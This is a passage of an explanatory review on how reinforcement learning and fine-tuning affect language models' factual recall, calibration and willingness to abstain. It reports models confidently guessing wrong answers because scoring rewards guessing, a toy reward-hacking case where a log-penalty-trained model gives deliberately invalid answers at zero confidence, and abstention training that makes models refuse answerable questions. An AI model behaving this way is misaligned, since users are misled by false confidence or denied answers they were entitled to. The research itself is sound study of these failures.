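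Telling four models to think step by step raised their accuracy on factual questions by an average of only 0.8 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions. The same instruction slightly lowered three of the models' accuracy in mathematics. Ma and Hewitt suggest that earlier training had already taught the models to reason well in mathematics but not when recalling facts. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation, since the instruction also raised its accuracy in mathematics, from 90.4% to 91.6%.

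Ma and Hewitt then rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to TriviaQA questions, without grading its thinking, and tested it on several sets.

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The gain on SimpleQA was too small to distinguish from chance. Ma and Hewitt don't mention removing test questions that repeat a training fact, so the TriviaQA figure may be somewhat too favourable.

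In these figures, an answer counts as correct if it contains the official answer. Under a stricter rule that required an exact match, the model's score on Natural Questions rose from 6.0% to 18.2%. Most of that increase must come from answering in the expected form, since the lenient score rose by only 4.2 points.

The trained model's thinking was slightly longer on average but not obviously better. When it corrected a mistake the original model had made, it often just reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote the stories in *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model named Rudyard Kipling at once. Training seems to have made a stored fact easier to access, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, rather than improved the model's reasoning.

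Accuracy in mathematics, which training didn't reward, also rose, from 80.9% to 83.9%. But when the model was told to think step by step, it scored 80.4% both before and after training, so it hadn't clearly become better at mathematics.

### Rewarding statements that match Wikipedia

Both experiments graded only final answers. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, also scored the sentences a model writes before its answer. A small program picks out the subject and object of each sentence, such as a novelist and a book, and counts how often their names occur close together in Wikipedia. A sentence gains 0.1 points if the count is at least 20, gets nothing if it is 5 to 19, loses 0.1 if it is 1 to 4, and loses 0.2 if it is zero. The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a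 count of at least 20.

This reward takes little computation, but it penalizes a true sentence about a subject that Wikipedia hardly covers as much as a false one. About a quarter of the sentences with a count of zero were true. The training could therefore make models worse on obscure subjects.

Researchers trained six open models with between 3 and 14 billion weights on questions from Natural Questions and WebQuestions. All six improved on all five test sets. The average gain was 8.1 points on PopQA and 2.3 points on SimpleQA, which had the smallest gain of the five. Unlike the models of Yang and colleagues, these could think before answering, which may be why they made some progress on SimpleQA.

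The training also rewarded correct final answers, so a comparison with the untrained models doesn't show how much the Wikipedia counts contributed. Fan and colleagues also found that after training, Llama-3.1-8B missed some questions it had previously answered correctly, sometimes because familiar background facts distracted it from the one the question asked for. The training scored wrong answers and refusals the same, so it gave the models no reason to abstain either.

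### Rewarding mathematics and code

Rewarding a model for accuracy on some facts and testing it on others is an undemanding test of whether gains in accuracy spread. Developers also reward models for solving problems in mathematics, logic and programming, where a program can check the solutions. Two studies from 2025 examined how this affects factual accuracy, and their results seem to conflict.

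Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that this kind of reinforcement learning causes far more hallucinations. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models that had either received this training or learned from the written reasoning of a model that had. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular falsehoods, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of the questions truthfully, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% truthfully. On HaluEval, where a model has to judge which of two answers is correct, V3 scored 70.6% and R1 scored 51.8%. They examined 200 questions that only V3 got right and found that most of R1's errors came from mistakes in its reasoning.

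For small models, the differences were too large to come from knowledge alone. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on R1's reasoning scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would score about 50%, perhaps because it often failed to give a usable answer. Among OpenAI's models, by contrast, the reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, scoring 70.2% against 62.6% on HaluEval.

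Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p, and only right answers earn a reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update for a right answer is the gradient g, and the update for a wrong answer is zero. The average update is then p × g and its variance is p(1 − p)g², so:

variance ÷ (average update)² = (1 − p) ÷ p

At p = 0.5, this ratio is 1, but at p = 0.01, it is 99. The model learns nothing from 99 attempts out of 100, then changes abruptly. Li and Ng also show that a model certain of a wrong answer can get stuck, because it never produces the right answer and so never earns a reward. Both results help explain why training might be unstable, but they describe only the questions used in training and don't predict what happens to others.

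Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that the effect depends on the method of training. They used SimpleQA and TriviaQA, which test recall. Here are some of their results, comparing each reasoning model with an ordinary counterpart:

| Training method | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of reasoning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
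| Examples of reasoning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Examples of reasoning alone | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Examples of reasoning alone | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

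Yao and colleagues noticed that some of the models that did worse kept repeating the same flawed idea in different words, while others gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. A fall from 45.4% to 15.5% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost two-thirds of its facts.

The comparisons are not perfect. The researchers couldn't run the base model behind DeepSeek-R1, so they used V3, which had already been post-trained. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the same weights with thinking on and off, which measures the benefit of thinking rather than of training.

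Both studies compared V3 with R1, and their results are compatible. R1 recalled more facts but was worse at rejecting popular falsehoods and at choosing between two proposed answers. The recall tests are more relevant to rare facts, and on those tests this training improved recall slightly when developers used both stages.

### OpenAI's o3 and the models since

A reasoning model can also give both more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI tested two reasoning models from 2025, o3 and o4-mini, on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, republished the results. The last column below is 100% minus the rates of right and wrong answers. If both rates are shares of all questions, that column consists mostly of abstentions.

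| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

On this reading, o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. It was more accurate but also guessed much more often, as one would expect if both accuracy and guessing spread to other questions. The smaller o4-mini was less accurate than o1 and hallucinated three times as often, which OpenAI, in a passage Willison quotes, attributes to smaller models having less world knowledge. Willison doubted that the results deserved so many headlines, and as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test.

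A company can evidently keep training models to reason without a steady rise in wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis's test of specialist facts, GPT-6 Astra gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5. OpenAI changed many things between these models, so the improvement can't be credited to a particular reward.

Rewarding factual accuracy in the reasoning itself is one possible remedy. Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions. For the factual questions, a program compared each sentence of the model's reasoning with Wikipedia passages, rewarding sentences the passages supported and penalizing those they contradicted. The model's score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, and its mathematics also improved.

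Rewards for longer answers need to cover more than accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from researchers at Meta, found that models rewarded only for the share of their claims that were true learned to write less detailed or less relevant answers. When the reward also counted detail and relevance, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and the answers became more detailed.

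### When training on facts does harm

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning a model on new knowledge encourages hallucinations. Kaplan and colleagues have since found that it does in small models, where learning invented facts about places made answers about real ones less accurate.

Fine-tuning on true answers can also make a model less accurate. When Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the official TriviaQA answers and left out the thinking, it got about 26% of the questions right, compared with 45.2% for the original model when forced to skip its thinking. Yang and colleagues found smaller effects. In their experiments, fine-tuning on official answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA score by about one point, while the other two models improved slightly.

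Reinforcement learning may have done less damage than fine-tuning in these experiments because of where the training answers come from. Fine-tuning moves the model towards the official answer even if the model has never encoded the fact. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers the model produces itself, so it seldom teaches the model new facts. This limits both what the model can learn and how much the training can disturb what it already knows.

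### Does a general concern for truth spread?

Training might give a model a general tendency to seek accurate answers, which would improve ungraded answers of every kind. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post on the forum LessWrong that came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, is a rare attempt to test this. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning, and lists seven ways to fall short of it, such as confirmation bias, repeating common wisdom and hiding conceptual confusion.

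Researchers trained models to do better on one measure of truth-seeking and then tested them on others. In about half of the combinations, the training made no difference or made results on the other measure worse. Rewarding accurate forecasts improved forecasts, but training on other measures did not improve them. Only two pairs of measures showed substantial transfer, and the measures in each pair covered the same subject area. For example, rewarding accurate forecasts also made a model's forecasts more consistent with each other.

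In one experiment, researchers listed the considerations in people's answers to open-ended questions and rewarded a model according to how many it mentioned. The model then did much better on other subjects and measures, mainly because it had learned to think at much greater length. It raised more considerations but wasn't clearly better at judging them. Training the same model on forecasts afterwards worked poorly.

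The study is not conclusive, as its authors stress. Some of its measures are too noisy to rule out transfer. One uses a model to judge answers to conceptual questions, and the model's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6. The study doesn't test rare facts, but it is a reason to doubt that rewarding care on one kind of question makes a model careful everywhere.

### How far the benefits reach

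The table sorts the main results by how closely the tested questions resemble the rewarded ones, starting with the closest.

| Rewarded questions | Tested questions | Change in accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Other facts in Natural Questions | +12 to +17 points | Yang and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Natural Questions | +4.2 points | Ma and Hewitt |
| Natural Questions and WebQuestions | PopQA | +4.4 to +13.1 points | Fan and colleagues |
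| Natural Questions and WebQuestions | SimpleQA | +1.0 to +4.2 points | Fan and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | SimpleQA | +0.6 points, possibly chance | Ma and Hewitt |
| Mainly mathematics, logic and code, after examples of reasoning | SimpleQA | +0.6 to +4.7 points | Yao and colleagues |
| Mainly mathematics, logic and code, without such examples | SimpleQA | −3.8 to +0.6 points | Yao and colleagues |
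| One measure of truth-seeking | Another measure | No gain, or a loss, in about half of the tests | *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* |

The first few rows are strong evidence against purely local pressure, at least among short factual questions. The gains tend to shrink further down the table, but the questions also get harder. SimpleQA's questions are less like the training questions, and many depend on facts that small models have never encoded, so either could explain the small gains.

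The result for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the gain depends heavily on how many facts a model has already encoded in its weights. R1 scored 4.7 points higher than V3 on SimpleQA, although its reinforcement learning mostly rewarded mathematics, logic and code. GPT-OSS-20B gained only 0.6 points from training on trivia, which is much closer to SimpleQA. But V3 could already answer 23.8% of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 3.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, so it had probably encoded many more facts that better recall could retrieve.

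## Do models know when they are guessing, and do they say so?

Better recall can't supply facts that a model never encoded, so it also matters whether the model can detect when it is guessing and report it. Right after pretraining, a model's answers usually vary more on questions it is likely to get wrong. Post-training often weakens this signal, and ordinary grading doesn't reward a model for reporting uncertainty. Developers can train models to report it, and this behavior generalizes fairly easily to other subjects. On rare facts, however, such training has mostly led to more abstentions and lower stated confidence rather than more correct answers.

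### Early evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) examined whether models can judge their own answers. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true, also with encouraging results.

They also trained models to estimate whether they could answer a question before proposing any answer. The estimate rose, as it should, when the prompt included relevant source material. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the estimates were less well calibrated there. A model's estimates can therefore roughly separate the questions it can answer from those it can't, even when the percentages are wrong.

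Later researchers often cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for two findings: models are well calibrated after pretraining, and reinforcement learning erodes this.

### Ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers read confidence from a model's behaviour in three main ways:

- **Token probability:** how probable the model made the words of its answer.
- **Stated confidence:** the percentage the model gives when asked how sure it is.
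- **Agreement:** how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times.

Measuring agreement takes a lot of compute because the model must answer each question many times. Token probability takes little compute, but the common practice of averaging it across an answer's tokens can be misleading. Suppose a model answers with a name made of three tokens, to which it gives probabilities of 30%, 99% and 99%. The average is 76%, but the probability that the model writes this name is only 0.30 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 29%. The last two tokens are nearly certain once the model has picked the first, so the average is high even though the choice of name was close to a guess.

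*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) compared several measures of confidence in Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers. The model answered 12.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.88, about as high as this accuracy allows, so it must have claimed to be nearly certain of almost every answer. The error was 0.85 for average token probability, but only 0.12 for a probe of the model's internal activity.

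The probe's error was low because its confidence was suitably low for such a hard test, but it couldn't pick out the few right answers. Damani and colleagues also measured how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, if one of each is picked at random. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.50. The probe scored 0.51, the stated percentages 0.50 and the token probabilities 0.42.

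### Why pretraining produces calibration

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by how often its answers agreed. They sampled 50 answers to each question and had another model group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If 35 of the 50 answers named Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

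Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated on both TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA when they answered without working through the question first. The smallest models were about as well calibrated as the largest. They gave fewer right answers, but their repeated answers to the same question also agreed less often.

The pretraining loss can explain this. Take the questions on which a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the time, and suppose that this answer is right only 60% of the time. The model's average loss from choosing between this answer and the others includes:

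−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model gave its favourite answer 60% of the time, its loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. Pretraining should therefore remove miscalibration when the adjustment is easy to learn. This assumes that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, for which they have only partial proofs.

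To make the adjustment, the model needs to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. It can do this for a short factual question, but hardly for a long calculation. As expected from this account, calibration failed when pretrained models worked through mathematics problems step by step. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the others, so the models were underconfident.

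This is encouraging for ungraded questions, because the calibration came from predicting text, not from any reward. It is less reassuring about the most obscure subjects. The account holds for a set of questions only if no easy adjustment would lower the loss on them. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is plausible when the set resembles a reasonably large share of the pretraining text. Village churches make up a tiny share, so poor calibration on them would barely affect the overall loss.

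Good calibration by agreement also doesn't mean that a model will report its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues found that the confidence percentages Qwen2.5-7B gave before any reinforcement learning already had a calibration error of 0.81 on SimpleQA. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models from the same family were well calibrated by agreement. A user who asks such a model once and reads its percentage gets almost none of the information that the agreement among 50 answers would give.

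### Confident mistakes about famous names

SimpleQA's questions are hard, but they aren't sorted by how rare the facts are. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) studied popularity directly, using GPT-3.5 and five small or medium-sized open models, all now outdated. It asked them who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, and it measured fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on each person or place.

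Across the three subjects, between about 40% and 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more famous than the right ones. The pattern was clearest in the basketball questions, where the median city GPT-3.5 wrongly named as a birthplace had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the right city. It also repeated the same cities, giving only about 13 different answers for every 100 mistakes. For films, however, the median wrong director had pages in 5 languages and the median right one in 21, so models don't always give a famous name when they are wrong.

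The models were also confident in their wrong answers, with an average confidence of 0.765. Ni and colleagues averaged token probabilities, so some of this confidence may come from the shortcut described above. That shortcut does not as easily explain why, for films and songs, models were generally more confident in a wrong answer if Wikipedia often mentioned it in the same articles as the subject of the question. A film's producer, for example, appears in many of the same documents as the film, and a model may confidently name the producer as the director. This link was no weaker in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights than in one with 7 billion. It disappeared for most models on the basketball questions, where players and cities seldom appear together.

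A program can use popularity to correct a model's confidence. When Ni and colleagues did this, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a similar problem in multiple-choice questions. Models' confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular their pick was, while their accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular picks to 3% for the most popular. The 3% may depend on how many famous wrong options the test included, but a calibrated model would still have become less confident as its accuracy fell. When the right choice was "none of the above", the models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

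These results fit with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, because all the models that Ni and colleagues tested had been through post-training.

### How post-training weakens the signal

Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B to find out which kind of training was responsible. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with direct preference optimization, was much worse.

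Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining, so it still penalizes overconfidence, but training on reward doesn't. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to a question, one 60% likely to be right and the other 40%. If it gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gives the first, its expected reward is 0.6. Training on reward therefore favours a model that gives the same answer every time, and sampling 50 answers no longer reveals that it was unsure.

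This is a side effect of the way reward improves accuracy. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, reward raised accuracy mainly by making models much more likely to give right answers they had seldom given before. The same process can make a wrong answer more frequent when it is the model's best guess, and nothing corrects that answer if the question is ungraded.

### Why guessing pays

Overconfidence would do less harm if models abstained when they had little chance of being right. But most grading, like the exams that Alexander describes, scores a wrong answer no lower than a blank. With one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of:

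p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining earns zero, so guessing is never worse. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect on benchmark scores by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini a score of −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4.

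The comparison is also evidence that a model can recognize many of its guesses. If o4-mini had declined a random 52% of the questions, it would have got only about 12% right. The newer model declined that many and still got 22% right, so it must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. However, these are different models, and OpenAI may have changed much more than how they respond to uncertainty.

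Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining well can be easier for a model than answering well. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer. This may be why models have trouble with obscure facts. Related material lets a model produce a plausible answer, but often not the right one.

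They argue that new tests that penalize wrong answers will help only a little as long as the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Some leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, still guess a lot on AA-Omniscience, even though it penalizes wrong answers.

### When the grader can't check the answer

People also choose which of two answers they prefer, and developers train reward models to imitate their choices. A person who has never heard of a village church can't easily tell whether it dates from 1342. If one answer gives that date and the other admits ignorance, she may well choose the date because it seems more helpful. Training would then reward specific answers about obscure subjects, whether or not they are true.

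*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) suggests that preference data may contain too few refusals or fail to reward them, but doesn't test this. The Mistral comparison is consistent with the idea but doesn't confirm it. Direct preference optimization can harm calibration even if the people choosing between responses are perfectly informed, because its loss doesn't reward honest probabilities.

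Training on human feedback can also discourage guessing. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that it can teach models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions to avoid a penalty for being wrong. They add that models may instead give generic answers that leave out rare details. The outcome presumably depends on whether the human graders or reward models penalize a false detail more than a missing one. The case that accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing is stronger, since it follows from the arithmetic alone.

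### The hallucination tax

Shi and colleagues measured how rewarding models for mathematics affects how often they abstain. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on questions with no answer, such as word problems with a vital number missing. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Shi and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax.

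They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing to answer those. The table compares refusal rates after ordinary training and after this mixed training. The factual questions come from SelfAware, which includes questions such as "where are all aliens located?"

| Model | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions |
|---|---|---|
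| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

None of the unanswerable training problems was factual, so refusal spread from mathematics to another subject. Learning to refuse also lowered accuracy on problems that do have answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. When unanswerable problems made up half the training data, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

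It is much less clear that the models learned to recognize their own ignorance. All the factual questions in Shi and colleagues' test were ones that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The test included no questions that somebody can answer but the model might not be able to, such as when a village church was built.

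Their reward also credits a refusal only when the question has no answer, not whenever the model doesn't know the answer. Let u be the probability that a question has no answer, and p the model's chance of being right if it has one. Refusing has an expected reward of u, and answering has an expected reward of (1 − u) × p. A model can usually tell that a question about a church's age has an answer, so u is close to zero and even a poor guess can have a higher expected reward than a refusal. If mixed training makes models more cautious about rare facts, it does so because the habit of refusing extends to questions where the reward doesn't favor it.

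### A reward for honest confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and a refusal, a model can give its best answer with a percentage. Damani and colleagues designed a reward for this, based on the Brier score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is:

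R = c − (q − c)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence, but only −0.01 at 10%. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as:

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero if the stated confidence equals the true chance, and lowers the reward otherwise. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the stated confidence is 30%, and −0.27 if it is 90%. The first term increases with p, so the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

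Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given at 30% confidence, scores about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores zero. In a toy experiment, Damani and colleagues had models predict which of five outcomes would come next. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time and got nothing right. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. When they repeated the comparison on ordinary questions, the logarithmic penalty didn't cause this failure, but the Brier-trained model still did slightly better.

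For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with too little evidence. The table compares the Brier reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The last column gives the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

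| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (the training task) | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Average of six other tests | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% → 60.8% | 0.38 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% → 12.1% | 0.88 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.60 |

Two of the six other tests, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, supplied no paragraphs, so the model had to answer from memory. Training it to express uncertainty when a document was missing therefore also helped it express uncertainty when it couldn't recall a fact. Training on mathematics had a similar but smaller effect, lowering calibration error from 0.84 to 0.54 on SimpleQA and from 0.43 to 0.10 on TriviaQA.

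One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The model with ordinary training named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The model trained with the Brier reward was also wrong, naming a Dr. David W. Schiedek, but it gave a useful warning by remarking that he wasn't a well-known figure in the field and stating a confidence of 25%.

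The model's stated confidence is least reliable on the hardest facts. On SimpleQA, it was right 12% of the time but claimed an average confidence of roughly 46%, an estimate that assumes it was overconfident throughout. It had learned to be less confident about such questions as a group, but its confidence in individual answers was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

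The Brier reward gives a model little incentive to get better at very hard questions. If a model honestly states its chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p². Raising p from 1% to 2% therefore adds only 0.0003, while raising it from 80% to 81% adds 0.0161. Ordinary reward increases by 0.01 in both cases. For rare facts, nearly all the benefit of the Brier reward has to come from more honest percentages.

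The average over six tests also hides some failures. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, both models were right about 90% of the time. The model with ordinary training gave high confidence to every answer and so happened to look well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.09. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 0.30, evidently because its stated confidence was too low. On unfamiliar tests, this model also gave mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 100%, though less so than the other model.

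Asking a model to reflect more helps less than training it with the Brier reward. When Damani and colleagues told the model with ordinary training to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage, its average error on the six other tests fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the Brier reward had an average error of 0.26 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

### Fewer wrong answers, or more right ones?

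Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models directly for abstaining. On short questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so a model scores best by refusing when its chance of being right is below 10%. The training questions came from TriviaQA and from mathematics, where a quarter of the problems had no answer.

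The results below are for two small open models, in the version of the training that graded only final answers. The last column covers responses that were neither right nor wrong, mostly refusals.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA | 33.7% → 41.2% | 65.9% → 18.8% | 0.4% → 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 2.7% → 0.7% | 70.6% → 5.0% | 26.7% → 94.3% |
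| MiMo-7B | TriviaQA | 36.5% → 43.3% | 61.5% → 26.9% | 2.0% → 29.8% |
| MiMo-7B | SimpleQA | 1.9% → 1.9% | 51.1% → 12.4% | 47.0% → 85.7% |

On TriviaQA, both models gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This fits the earlier finding that reward on trivia improves recall, though better formatting may have helped. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B gave 93% fewer wrong answers but fewer right ones too, and MiMo-7B's share of right answers didn't change.

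The models showed some skill in choosing which questions to refuse. Of the SimpleQA questions that Qwen3-4B attempted, it got about 4% right before training and 12% afterwards. It had become better at recognizing guesses, but most of its attempts were still wrong. With a reward that favours answering whenever the chance of success exceeds 10%, even a perfectly trained model would sometimes give an answer that was probably false.

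Early in training, MiMo-7B's share of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply while its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy rose substantially only after the error rate had levelled off. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns to stop giving false answers before it learns to give true ones.

### Refusals in long answers

Wang and colleagues then tested whether this caution extended to open-ended questions that call for long answers. On FActScore, a difficult test of this kind, human readers found that Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the questions and MiMo-7B about 20%.

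Another drawback was that the answers got shorter. The average number of claims in Qwen3-4B's FActScore responses fell from 16.6 to 5.2, while the share of claims that were true rose from 28.7% to 52.2%. That works out to a drop from about 4.8 true and 11.8 false claims per response to 2.7 true and 2.5 false. The responses lost most of their false claims, but also nearly half of their true ones.

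Another version of the training avoided this loss in Qwen3-4B. The model summarized its reasoning, and the grader checked the summary. Qwen3-4B's responses then contained about 6.1 true claims and 1.9 false ones, better than before on both counts. MiMo-7B's true claims, however, fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.1 per response.

Effects on mathematics were mixed too. In the version that graded only final answers, Qwen3-4B's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 62.5% to 55.0%, while MiMo-7B's rose from 49.2% to 66.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect their data were worse than the data Qwen's developers used.

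Wang and colleagues describe the refusals as caution that spread from short questions to long answers. But the same training run also graded long answers, and gave full marks for accuracy only if every claim was true, so a model could have learned directly from those grades that a long answer about an obscure subject was likely to score poorly. To test whether caution spreads from short questions, researchers would have to reward only short answers and then test long ones.

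Wang and colleagues trained a model with an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" in half of its prompts. When they tested it on unanswerable questions without the instruction, it refused none of them. The model had learned to admit ignorance only when told that it could. Few people asking a chatbot a casual question would think to add such an instruction. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put one in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before a user's question.

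## Are models more careful when a mistake would matter?

A prompt can let a model say "I don't know" and state the penalty for a wrong answer. Several leading models abstain more when the stated penalty goes up, but not nearly enough, and many other models hardly react. Models may also answer medical questions more accurately than trivia if developers have worked harder on medicine, but nobody seems to have measured this properly.

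### When is an answer worth the risk?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns nothing. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

The expected score is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). The table shows this threshold for three penalties, and the expected score for three levels of p.

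| Penalty for an error | Answer only if p is above | Score at p = 60% | Score at p = 80% | Score at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The net score on AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong. That threshold is reasonable for a pub quiz, but it would be reckless to apply it to a prescription, where a wrong answer can seriously harm someone.

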